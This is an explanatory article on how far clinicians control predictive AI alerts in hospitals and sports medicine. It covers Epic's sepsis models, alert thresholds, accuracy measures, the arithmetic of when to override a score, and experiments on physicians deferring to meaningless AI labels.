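# Clinicians' authority over predictive AI alerts in hospitals and sports medicine

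## What is a predictive alert, and what does it mean for a clinician to be in charge of it?

Hospitals and sports teams use software models to estimate or rank how likely a person is to suffer a particular harm soon. The model produces a number called a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, which the hospital or team has usually chosen itself, the software sends staff a notification called a predictive alert. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

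WHO's *Sepsis* (2024) defines sepsis as a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Deterioration is a hospital patient's decline toward intensive care or death. Scores that predict it typically cover the next 12 to 48 hours, according to *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*. In sports medicine, injury risk is the chance that an athlete who trains and competes as planned will get hurt in the coming days or weeks.

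Hospitals and regulators nearly always say that a clinician keeps the final decision. Toro-Tobon notes in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what medical AI produces. The legal scholar Nicholson Price observes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that much of the work of keeping these tools safe therefore falls to the individual provider. The provider's ability to do that work depends heavily on choices other people made earlier.

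Predictive alerts are easy to confuse with other hospital software. Older warning systems apply a fixed rule. The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, assigns points to seven vital-sign measurements, so a nurse can add up the points by hand and see which measurement pushed the total over the threshold. A predictive model combines many more inputs, using weights that a computer has fitted to data from past patients, and few people at a bedside could redo the calculation. Some newer scores blur this distinction because they are little more than NEWS with a laboratory test added. An image reader, such as a program that marks a suspicious nodule on an ultrasound scan, identifies something already in the picture, so the clinician can check the same picture. A predictive alert often concerns an event that has not happened yet, so the clinician may have nothing to look at that would show whether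 the alert is right. A chatbot responds to a question, whereas a predictive alert appears without a request, sometimes about a patient the clinician was not thinking about.

### From patient data to a score

Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, describe one deterioration alert from start to finish at a 605-bed academic hospital at Stanford. Nurses take vital signs, the laboratory returns results, and Epic's model uses the latest available values of 31 physiological measures. At this step, ward staff decide what to measure, how often, and when to enter it in the record. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, point out that a vital sign often has two times, when a nurse took it and when it was entered in the record, and that a live model can use the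 reading only after the second.

Epic built the model long before Stanford used it on patients. It is a logistic regression, which weights each input and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Every 15 minutes, it gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100. Epic also defined deterioration as a transfer to intensive care, a resuscitation call, a call to the rapid response team (the staff who assess ward patients who may be getting worse), or death.

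Some hospitals share this stage with the vendor. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, Epic set the structure and inputs of the newer sepsis model, and the hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, then ran it for almost six months, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Someone also has to choose a definition of sepsis, and the choice can greatly change the number of cases. Among the same 198,494 visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under one standard definition and 2,366 under another. They also warn that a score of 60 on this model does not mean a 60% risk.

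### The threshold

Clinicians at Stanford chose a threshold of 65 based on a trial on 6,232 hospital stays between January and May 2020, ten months before the study of the alert began. They wanted warning 6 to 18 hours ahead because shorter notice would leave too little time to respond. Epic had not required any such lead time in its own testing.

Anyone who sets an alert threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, and a few standard measures describe that trade. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a worked example with 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis, and a threshold of 25.

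- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. It was 62%, so the model flagged about 650 of the sepsis cases and missed about 400.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged. It was 87.6%, which sounds high until one applies the remaining 12.4% to nearly 31,000 stays without sepsis and gets more than 3,800 false alerts.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have, or go on to have, the condition. It was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.
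- AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It was 0.86. AUROC summarizes the ranking over all possible thresholds, so on its own it gives no idea how many alerts a ward will get.

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, data scientists show the clinical team how a model would perform at several alert thresholds and let the team choose one. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model and ten months of data. A strict threshold produces 72 alerts, about seven a month, of which 39 are right, and misses 166 true cases. A looser one produces 494 alerts, about 49 a month, of which 154 are right, and misses 51. The better choice depends on who responds to the alerts. The strict threshold makes sense if each alert sends a scarce specialist to the bedside, and the looser one makes sense if the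 ward team can screen the alerts first. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) propose agreeing first on how many alerts a unit can handle, then deriving the threshold from that number.

A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's alert threshold. Wong and colleagues studied Epic's sepsis model in four health systems and found that the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another. Before an alert reaches a doctor, someone has already chosen the threshold, and with it roughly how many false alarms the doctor will get for each true one.

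### Message, recipient, protocol, action

Stanford's designers asked physicians, residents and nurses how they wanted to be notified of high scores. Most preferred to see only the high-risk patients. The team built a flag icon for the patient list, a banner that appears when someone opens the chart, and an interruptive message sent to mobile devices the first time a patient crosses the threshold. The team also hid the score itself. The model's AUROC was 0.70, and the designers feared that users would read a score of 90 as meaningfully worse than a 70, so the banner instead shows that flagged patients have a 1 in 5 chance of needing intensive care or a rapid response team in the next 6 to 18 hours.

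Hospitals also decide who will receive an alert before it fires. Stanford planned to notify only physicians at first and add nurses unit by unit. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes a different arrangement for alerts from wearable monitors. A technician at a central station, who never meets the patient, reviews each alert and dismisses about half. A remote nurse then reviews the rest before the bedside nurse or the emergency team hears of any. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review of sepsis models, calls the choice of recipient central and finds that studies handle it inconsistently.

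A protocol is a standing set of steps that staff are expected to follow once a trigger is met. Stanford's protocol leaves room for judgment. The recipient first assesses the patient and decides whether the alert is relevant and accurate, then meets with the team to agree on the likely cause, any change in care and what to do if the patient gets worse, and records the result. The Korean hospitals in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* required no particular response. Nurses and physicians saw scores of 90 or higher and decided for themselves what to do. Pressure to follow set steps can also come from outside the hospital. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* credits SEP-1, the US government measure on which hospitals report their quality of sepsis care, with speeding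 the adoption of treatment guidelines.

The last step is the action, which may be giving an antibiotic, transferring the patient, monitoring more closely or doing nothing. The steps are the same in sport. Team staff choose what to measure, where to set the threshold and whether the physiotherapist, the doctor or the coach is alerted first. The action may be a lighter session or a return-to-play decision, which determines whether and when an injured or at-risk athlete may train or compete.

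### Overriding, deferring and tuning out

An override is a considered decision not to do what an alert, or the protocol tied to it, calls for, so dismissing an alert by reflex does not count. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, describes a ward nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient she has examined and found stable. After weeks of false alarms, dismissing the message has become a reflex. This is alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts caused by too many unhelpful ones. A computer log may record the reflex and a reasoned refusal as the same click.

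Automation bias is the opposite failing and takes two forms. A clinician may follow wrong advice despite other evidence, for instance by giving antibiotics to a patient who shows no sign of infection, or may miss a problem the system did not flag. In the same essay, a newly qualified professional delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because no alert has appeared. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical software, calls this habit of treating a low score or the absence of an alert as reassurance "AI omission trust". The absence of an alert would have been a poor guide at Stanford's threshold, where sensitivity was 0.20 and about four in five events had no prior alert.

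### Five conditions of authority

Clinician authority is the real ability of a responsible clinician to accept, change or refuse what an alert calls for. Recent writers largely agree on what this takes. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, argue that meaningful supervision of a system requires enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it, and European law requires something similar. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists knowledge of the system, time to assess it, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. For an alert about one patient, this means the clinician needs information the score lacks, enough time, the competence to judge, permission to refuse, and protection from being penalized for a reasoned refusal.

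A clinician who has only the model's inputs can do little more than reproduce its result less accurately. Martin-Loeches and Cai write that the structured record leaves out the overall impression at the bedside, the effort of breathing, the circulation in the skin and the response to treatment. They cite evidence that this knowledge improves prediction, since adding nurses' worry to an early warning score based on vital signs raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91. The nurse may well know more of this than the doctor who reads the alert on another floor.

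Clinicians in most hospitals have little time. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, reports that Price doubts rushed clinicians can give AI the scrutiny that current rules assume. With sepsis, clinicians also face a deadline. According to *The evolution of sepsis care*, the 2026 international guidelines call for antibiotics within one hour when sepsis is highly probable and within three when it is only possible. The time a clinician has to judge the probability of sepsis therefore depends on that probability.

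Competence here means having clinical skill and knowing what event the score predicts, over what period, and how often flagged patients in this hospital turn out to have the condition. Tambone and colleagues do not expect clinicians to reconstruct a model's internal workings. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a clinician cannot inspect the training data or detect alone that a model's accuracy is falling, and leaves local evaluation and monitoring to the hospital.

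Permission to overrule an alert has to be specific. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that each institution name the person who reviews an AI-influenced decision and state what that person may reverse. A clinician who may only object has less authority. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used newborns' discharge from hospital as its test case, found that staff who recognized or escalated a concern did not necessarily gain control over the final decision. A nurse who may phone a doctor about a doubtful alert, but must start the protocol in the meantime, cannot refuse the alert.

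Duke Health's list omits the last condition, but the difficulty of overriding an alert affects whether clinicians do it, even if one could argue that a professional ought to bear some discomfort for a patient's sake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the effort and the risk to one's reputation as part of whether stepping in is feasible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that overseers who are unwilling to make the necessary effort are ineffective even when they have the power and the knowledge. Toro-Tobon shows how overriding can be harder than agreeing, using the example of a thyroid nodule that a doctor judges harmless and an AI tool flags as suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor must document and justify the choice and risk liability if the tool proves right. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Dr. Patel, a hospital physician,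 reports seeing colleagues hesitate because they were uncomfortable overriding a recommendation, and seeing antibiotics started because an alert had raised the possibility of infection. A hospital can still ask clinicians for a reason, but problems arise when it does so only if they reject a recommendation.

The five conditions don't imply that clinicians should refuse alerts often. Dr. Brodkin, who replies to Patel in the same article, values alerts because tired and interrupted doctors overlook things. A clinician who meets all five conditions is in charge of the alerts even if they accept every one, so you can't tell who has authority from the number of overrides.

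### An invented case

A hospital's policy states that the physician makes the final decision on every sepsis alert. At three in the morning, the night doctor, Hannah Weir, gets an alert on her phone about a man who had a hip operation two days earlier and now has a fast pulse and a slight fever. The protocol calls for blood cultures and antibiotics within the hour.

The man's pain pump had come loose. His nurse has just fixed it and his pulse is already falling, but the alert went only to Weir, so she doesn't know that the loose pump explains it. She can't go and check because she is with a bleeding patient two floors down. The alert shows a score of 71, which Weir reads as a 71% chance of sepsis. Nobody has told her that only about one in seven flagged patients at this hospital has it. She would still rather examine him before giving antibiotics, but she can't decline the alert without approval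 from the senior physician, who is asleep at home. She also remembers a slide at last month's staff meeting that named the doctors who had declined alerts but left out their reasons. There was no similar slide about doctors who had treated patients needlessly.

She taps "accept." The record shows that a physician reviewed the alert and ordered treatment at 3:09.

Fixing only one of these conditions would probably not have changed the order. If the nurse had also received the alert and called about the pump, Weir would still have had to wake her superior to decline. A working "decline" button would have made little difference to a doctor who believed the risk was 71%.

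## How accurate are the scores, and when should a clinician overrule one?

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at their own medical center. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US institute that supported the research, reports that sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays and that the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, while sending alerts on 18% of all patients. MedCity News (2021) quotes the first author, Andrew Wong, as saying that the model "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

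Karandeep Singh, another of the researchers, said the two sets of figures differed because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained the model on stays that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded any score that came after a clinician had acted. Singh concludes in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

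### Version 2

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it to its own past patients. In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was between 0.13 and 0.26, so staff would have to assess four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The team also ran version 1 silently on the same patients. Its positive predictive value was 0.07 to 0.14, and it did worse than version 2 at every site and every threshold.

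Those figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and the same patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that will begin within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares the two ways of counting on the same hospital stays. Judging each score instead of each patient lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts for every true one from six to 24. The usual method, which judges each patient, produces better figures because it takes a septic patient's highest score from the hours just before onset and ignores that patient's earlier false alarms.

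The hospitals in that study, part of the Tufts system near Boston, ran the model untuned, and tuned versions have done better on similar counts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period, which reduces their number. But when the Tufts researchers simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had silenced later alerts that mattered.

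Accuracy also varies with the patient. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly every patient's record shows signs of illness and the model has less information to distinguish between them. At Tufts, the model wrongly flagged about a third of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. The model is therefore much less accurate on a geriatric ward than the hospital's overall figures suggest.

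Researchers at Northwell Health in New York pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the average AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for the readmission model and 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, consistently below Epic's own figures. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and pointed to the 2026 validation of its current sepsis model. The reply is fair for sepsis, since Wong and colleagues found a clear improvement. However, they also report that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, so the old results are the relevant ones for patients there.

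A complicated model does not always beat a simple one. A study at seven Yale New Haven hospitals compared six warning scores on 362,926 patient visits. Epic's Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.808, the far simpler NEWS 0.831, and a machine-learning score called eCART 0.895, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short*. The article adds that a Vanderbilt study had found Epic's index better than NEWS, so a hospital would need to compare the scores on its own patients.

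### Scores that echo the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient has an infection and orders a blood culture, which is entered in the patient's record. If the model uses such orders to predict sepsis, the score rises and the doctor gets an alert for possible sepsis. The alert may well be correct, but she learns nothing from it because she already suspected an infection.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, using version 1, which took antibiotics as an input. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores that came after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a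 blood culture or a lactate blood test), the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria.

Part of that fall occurred simply because the record holds less data early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so having less data early on may account for a good share of version 1's drop, though version 1 dropped further.

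Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, explain why routine checks miss a model's reliance on clinicians' own decisions. Checks for data leakage are designed to find information from after the prediction, such as a discharge code. A doctor's order is already in the record when the model runs, so it passes. They cite research on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no vital signs, laboratory results or clinical notes. These models came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record.

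The 2026 studies put version 2 through similar tests.

| Model and site | Source | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | Kamran and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Version 2, Michigan | Wong and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Version 2, Oregon | Wong and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Version 2, Emory | Wong and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.89 |
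| Version 2, MetroHealth | Wong and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.75 (lactate orders only) |

The two Michigan rows aren't strictly comparable because the studies covered different years and defined sepsis differently, and only Kamran and colleagues counted fluids as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. But version 2 also beat version 1 before clinicians recognized sepsis when Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, so the improvement is real. In the cases version 2 caught, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the site.

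The Mass General Brigham result is harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in accuracy when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or the first antibiotic, but a large drop when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. A lactate order may simply be the earliest sign that a clinician is worried. In Kamran and colleagues' data, it was the first of the four orders in 47% of sepsis stays.

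Even the favorable results have two gaps. Yang and colleagues point out that an order is only a stand-in for a doctor's suspicion. A worried doctor may first ask for more frequent vital signs, and the model receives those readings before any order that the test would count. Also, Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so every "true case" in their study is one that somebody eventually treated. Their test can show that the model was early, but not that it finds patients whom doctors would have missed altogether.

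A clinician can treat an alert as new evidence if it came before anyone had acted on a suspicion, but she should be slow to count it as a second opinion if it came an hour after she ordered a blood culture herself.

### One thousand patients, and one finding

In the Michigan data, version 2 had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%, and 4.1% of patients had sepsis. For 1,000 patients, these rates give the following results.

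| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

A flagged patient has a 13% chance of sepsis (25 in 188), compared with 2% for an unflagged patient, which is still about half the starting risk.

The table leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on the model in the first hour until a blood count is back, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, or about 18 more for every 41 in the table. With them included, the model flags roughly 25 of every 59 cases.

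When a doctor examines a flagged patient and finds something, the likelihood ratio measures how much that finding should change her estimate of the chance of sepsis. It is the share of patients with sepsis who have the finding, divided by the share of patients without sepsis who have it. Suppose the finding is a harmless and convincing explanation for a fast pulse, like the loose pain pump in Hannah Weir's case. If it turns up in 10% of flagged patients with sepsis and 50% of those without (percentages invented for the arithmetic), the likelihood ratio is 0.2. Among the 188 flagged patients, about 2.5 with sepsis and 81.5 without would have such an explanation, so a flagged patient who has one has about a 3% chance of sepsis (2.5 out of 84).

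The general method is to convert the risk to odds, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, and convert back to a risk by dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds. A risk of 13%, for example, is odds of 0.13 to 0.87, or 0.15.

- With a ratio of 0.2, the odds become 0.03 and the risk about 3%.
- With a ratio of 5, for a finding such as mottled skin if it were five times as common in sepsis, the odds become 0.75 and the risk about 43%.

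The same worrying finding in an unflagged patient would raise the risk from 2% to about 9%. A clinician can also overrule the model when it hasn't issued an alert.

This assumes that the finding adds information the model lacks. The likelihood ratio has to hold among patients the model has already flagged. A fast pulse is usually part of the reason for the alert, so a doctor who raises the 13% because the pulse is fast counts the pulse twice. A general feeling that the patient looks ill may be only partly new information. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* describes clinicians reading signs in the face and body that the structured record doesn't contain, but the feeling may also come partly from a glance at the monitor.

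The 13% starting figure is an average for all patients above the threshold, and it covers the rest of the hospital stay. At Michigan, only 3% of individual scores above the threshold came within 12 hours of the onset of sepsis. A doctor deciding whether to act tonight should therefore start nearer to 3%. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 would then raise her estimate to about 13%.

### When the risk is high enough to treat

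A risk of 3% or 43% does not settle what to do. That depends on what treatment gains for a patient who has sepsis and what it costs one who doesn't. Call the gain B and the cost H, measured in the same units, and call the probability of sepsis p. Treating is worthwhile on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranged, this gives the treatment threshold:

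p > H ÷ (H + B)

If the gain is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, so the doctor should treat a flagged patient whose risk is 13% but not the one whose risk is 3%. If the gain is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%, and the alert justifies treatment only when combined with the worrying finding. If the gain is fifty times the harm, the threshold is about 2%, and she should treat even the patient whose fast pulse has a good explanation. "He probably doesn't have it" is therefore a poor reason to override the alert, since it is true of nearly everyone the model flags. She should override only if the risk, given everything she knows, is below the threshold for this particular action.

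The action matters because each one has its own B and H. A second look at the patient takes little time, so it is worthwhile even when the risk is very low. Antibiotics can cause harm, and a transfer to intensive care takes a bed from someone else. The same formula works for a flagged athlete, with a healthy player's missed match as the harm.

B, the benefit of treating now, also depends on what would happen otherwise. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. That is a strong reason not to wait until morning, but a much weaker reason to skip a ten-minute examination. Treating now gains little over treating in ten minutes, so B is small and the threshold for treating without the examination is high. In many cases the sensible override is to examine the patient first.

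Dutta and colleagues also compared the model with treating everyone and treating no one, across a range of treatment thresholds. The model gave a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms do little harm. Its positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any alert threshold. By the formula, a treatment threshold above 50% means that treating a patient without sepsis does more harm than treating a patient with sepsis does good. No score from this model would be enough to justify such an action without other evidence.

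### Why overrides are hard to grade

It is hard to judge clinicians' overrides by what happened to the patients, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two medical examples. A warning that a patient will be readmitted can prompt care that prevents the readmission, which makes the warning look false. A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look right.

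van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work through a hypothetical case. A hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients palliative radiotherapy, so it builds a model of six-month survival from the speed of tumor growth and reserves treatment for those whom the model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital has taken treatment away from exactly the patients it helped, they now die sooner still, and the model separates the two groups even better than before.

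They then prove, for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment, that AUROC can rise after launch whether the model harms patients or helps them. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats high-risk patients effectively, the AUROC falls, because some of the people the model ranked highest no longer have the event. They also show that if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after launch, the model is useless for decisions, because using it changed nothing.

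Wong and colleagues counted a patient with failing organs as septic if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A doubtful alert may therefore count as correct if a doctor accepts it and orders both, but as false if the doctor declines it. They acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no change in sepsis rates after version 2 arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, although all four systems had already been using alerts from version 1.

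If doctors decide not to treat 100 flagged patients, each with a 3% risk of sepsis, about three will turn out to have it. A reviewer who sees only those three charts will see three bad overrides, even if all 100 decisions were right on the evidence at the time. If the doctors had treated everyone, the other 97 would have received antibiotics and mostly done well, and nobody would have had reason to review their cases.

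Hospitals can partly get around this by first running the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, so that no one acts on the scores. They can also compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who are nearly alike except that only the first group triggers the response. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) builds on this design. The standard version assumes that one patient's alert has no effect on another's care, which is doubtful on a ward where patients share a nurse. Even where the design works, it measures whether alerts help on average and can't show whether a particular doctor was right to override one.

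### The case against a human final say

The best argument against giving clinicians the last word is that, contrary to what has been assumed so far, they may not use their extra information well. Suppose the score is more accurate than the clinician. She overrides it only when the two disagree, and if the score is usually right in those disagreements, her overrides make decisions worse and harm some patients, however experienced and well-intentioned she is.

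*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, had covered 420 papers by October 2026 and put the loss at 0.35 standard deviations. It also found that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. That finding supports giving clinicians the score but doesn't settle who should make the decision.

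Research outside medicine suggests that people can overrule the wrong recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to step in on the least accurate ones. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports that people often misjudge when to override an algorithm, even when they have information it lacks. It also reports that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override low-risk scores for Black defendants.

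Replying to the accuracy argument, Hatherley (2025) claims in *Data over dialogue* that a more accurate system need not give patients better outcomes, partly because people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgments. A less accurate system that they can interpret may do more good. That is true, but a defender of the accuracy argument can answer that the gap between accuracy and outcomes exists because a human decides how to act on the score, and that removing the human would close it.

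A stronger reply is to dispute that the score makes better decisions than a clinician here. Acting on the score alone at Michigan would mean treating 163 people without sepsis to treat 25 with it. A clinician with only modest skill at telling the two groups apart would improve on that, if she didn't dismiss too many of the 25. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* notes that earlier risk scores for acute illness varied in performance or were inferior to clinicians' informed judgment. Those scores are older than version 2, so the comparison needs repeating.

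Whether a doctor should defer to a more accurate model also depends on who is usually right when they disagree, which overall accuracy doesn't show. A doctor could be worse than the model across all patients and still be right in most of the few cases where she overrides it. Some people seem to manage this. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes child-welfare workers who departed from a risk score more often when the software had displayed it wrongly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. *Man and machine* (2026), on algorithms in court, cites a study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. A hospital would still have to find out which of its doctors are usually right when they override the model, and which of their reasons for doing so are reliable.

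I expect the accuracy argument to hold when a doctor rereads the same vital signs and reaches a different view, because the model already uses those signs, probably more consistently. The argument is much weaker when the doctor has found the loose pain pump. It has no bearing on the choice of B and H, because two patients with the same 13% risk may differ in how well they tolerate antibiotics or how much more treatment they want, and a better estimate of the risk would not show anyone how to weigh those differences.

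## Do clinicians follow scores that are wrong?

A clinician's final say protects patients from a bad score only if she notices that it is bad, which is difficult with a risk score. If a model gives a patient a 13% chance of sepsis and he turns out not to have it, the score was not wrong, because a 13% chance means that 87 in every 100 patients like him will not have sepsis. A risk score is wrong when the people it ranks as high risk are no more likely than anyone else to suffer the event, or much less likely than the score implies, and clinicians can see this only over many patients. Few researchers have tested how clinicians respond to that kind of error. Most experiments use a wrong image reading or a wrong chatbot diagnosis, where a single case can expose the mistake.

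### A label that meant nothing

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report the experiments that come closest to testing a wrong risk score in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited 120 physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the 105 who passed attention checks. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and could give them a drug that was still in development. An AI system had supposedly sorted the patients into 30 who were highly sensitive to the drug and 30 who were not. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient recovered.

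The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled sensitive and 56% of those labeled insensitive. Afterward they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both (70 minus 20), but the average rating was 69.5 for the patients labeled sensitive and 51 for those labeled insensitive.

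Unequal treatment made the error harder to notice. At these rates, a typical physician treats about 27 of the 30 "sensitive" patients, and 19 of the 30 recover. She treats about 17 of the 30 "insensitive" patients, and 14 of the 30 recover. The "sensitive" patients really do better, but only because more of them got the drug. To discover this, she would have to compare only the treated patients, who recover at the same rate in both groups. She also leaves only about three "sensitive" patients untreated, so she sees little of how such patients do without the drug. This may be why the physicians overrated the drug in the "sensitive" group and were about right in the "insensitive" group.

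Hospital staff can make the same mistake. If they watch flagged patients more closely and treat them sooner, a useless alert could seem to identify the patients who benefit most from treatment.

In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients, or about 21 of 30, recovered whether or not they took it, so this time the overall recovery rates didn't support the label. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "sensitive" patients and 37% of the "insensitive" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the right answer was zero. A physician who counted only recoveries after treatment would have counted about 16 in the "sensitive" group and eight in the other. The evidence against the drug was in the untreated patients, including the roughly 19 "insensitive" patients the average physician left without it, about 13 of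 whom recovered anyway.

The AI label explains only part of this result. It accounts for the 20-point gap between the two ratings, because the groups differed in no other way. But Vinas and colleagues cite research showing that people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better on their own, so the physicians might have done the same without any AI.

It is less clear whether the physicians were biased or sensibly cautious. They knew nothing about the disease or the patients' histories, and they didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that the physicians' deference may have been reasonable. That defense is somewhat persuasive for the first experiment, where one physician's results could not rule out a modest real difference between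 the groups. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more between their recovery rates about a third of the time. The defense is much weaker for the second experiment, where a rating of 47 for the "insensitive" patients contradicted what a typical physician had seen in 11 treated and 19 untreated people. Vinas and colleagues add that a doctor could follow the label when deciding whom to treat and still base her rating of the drug on the recoveries.

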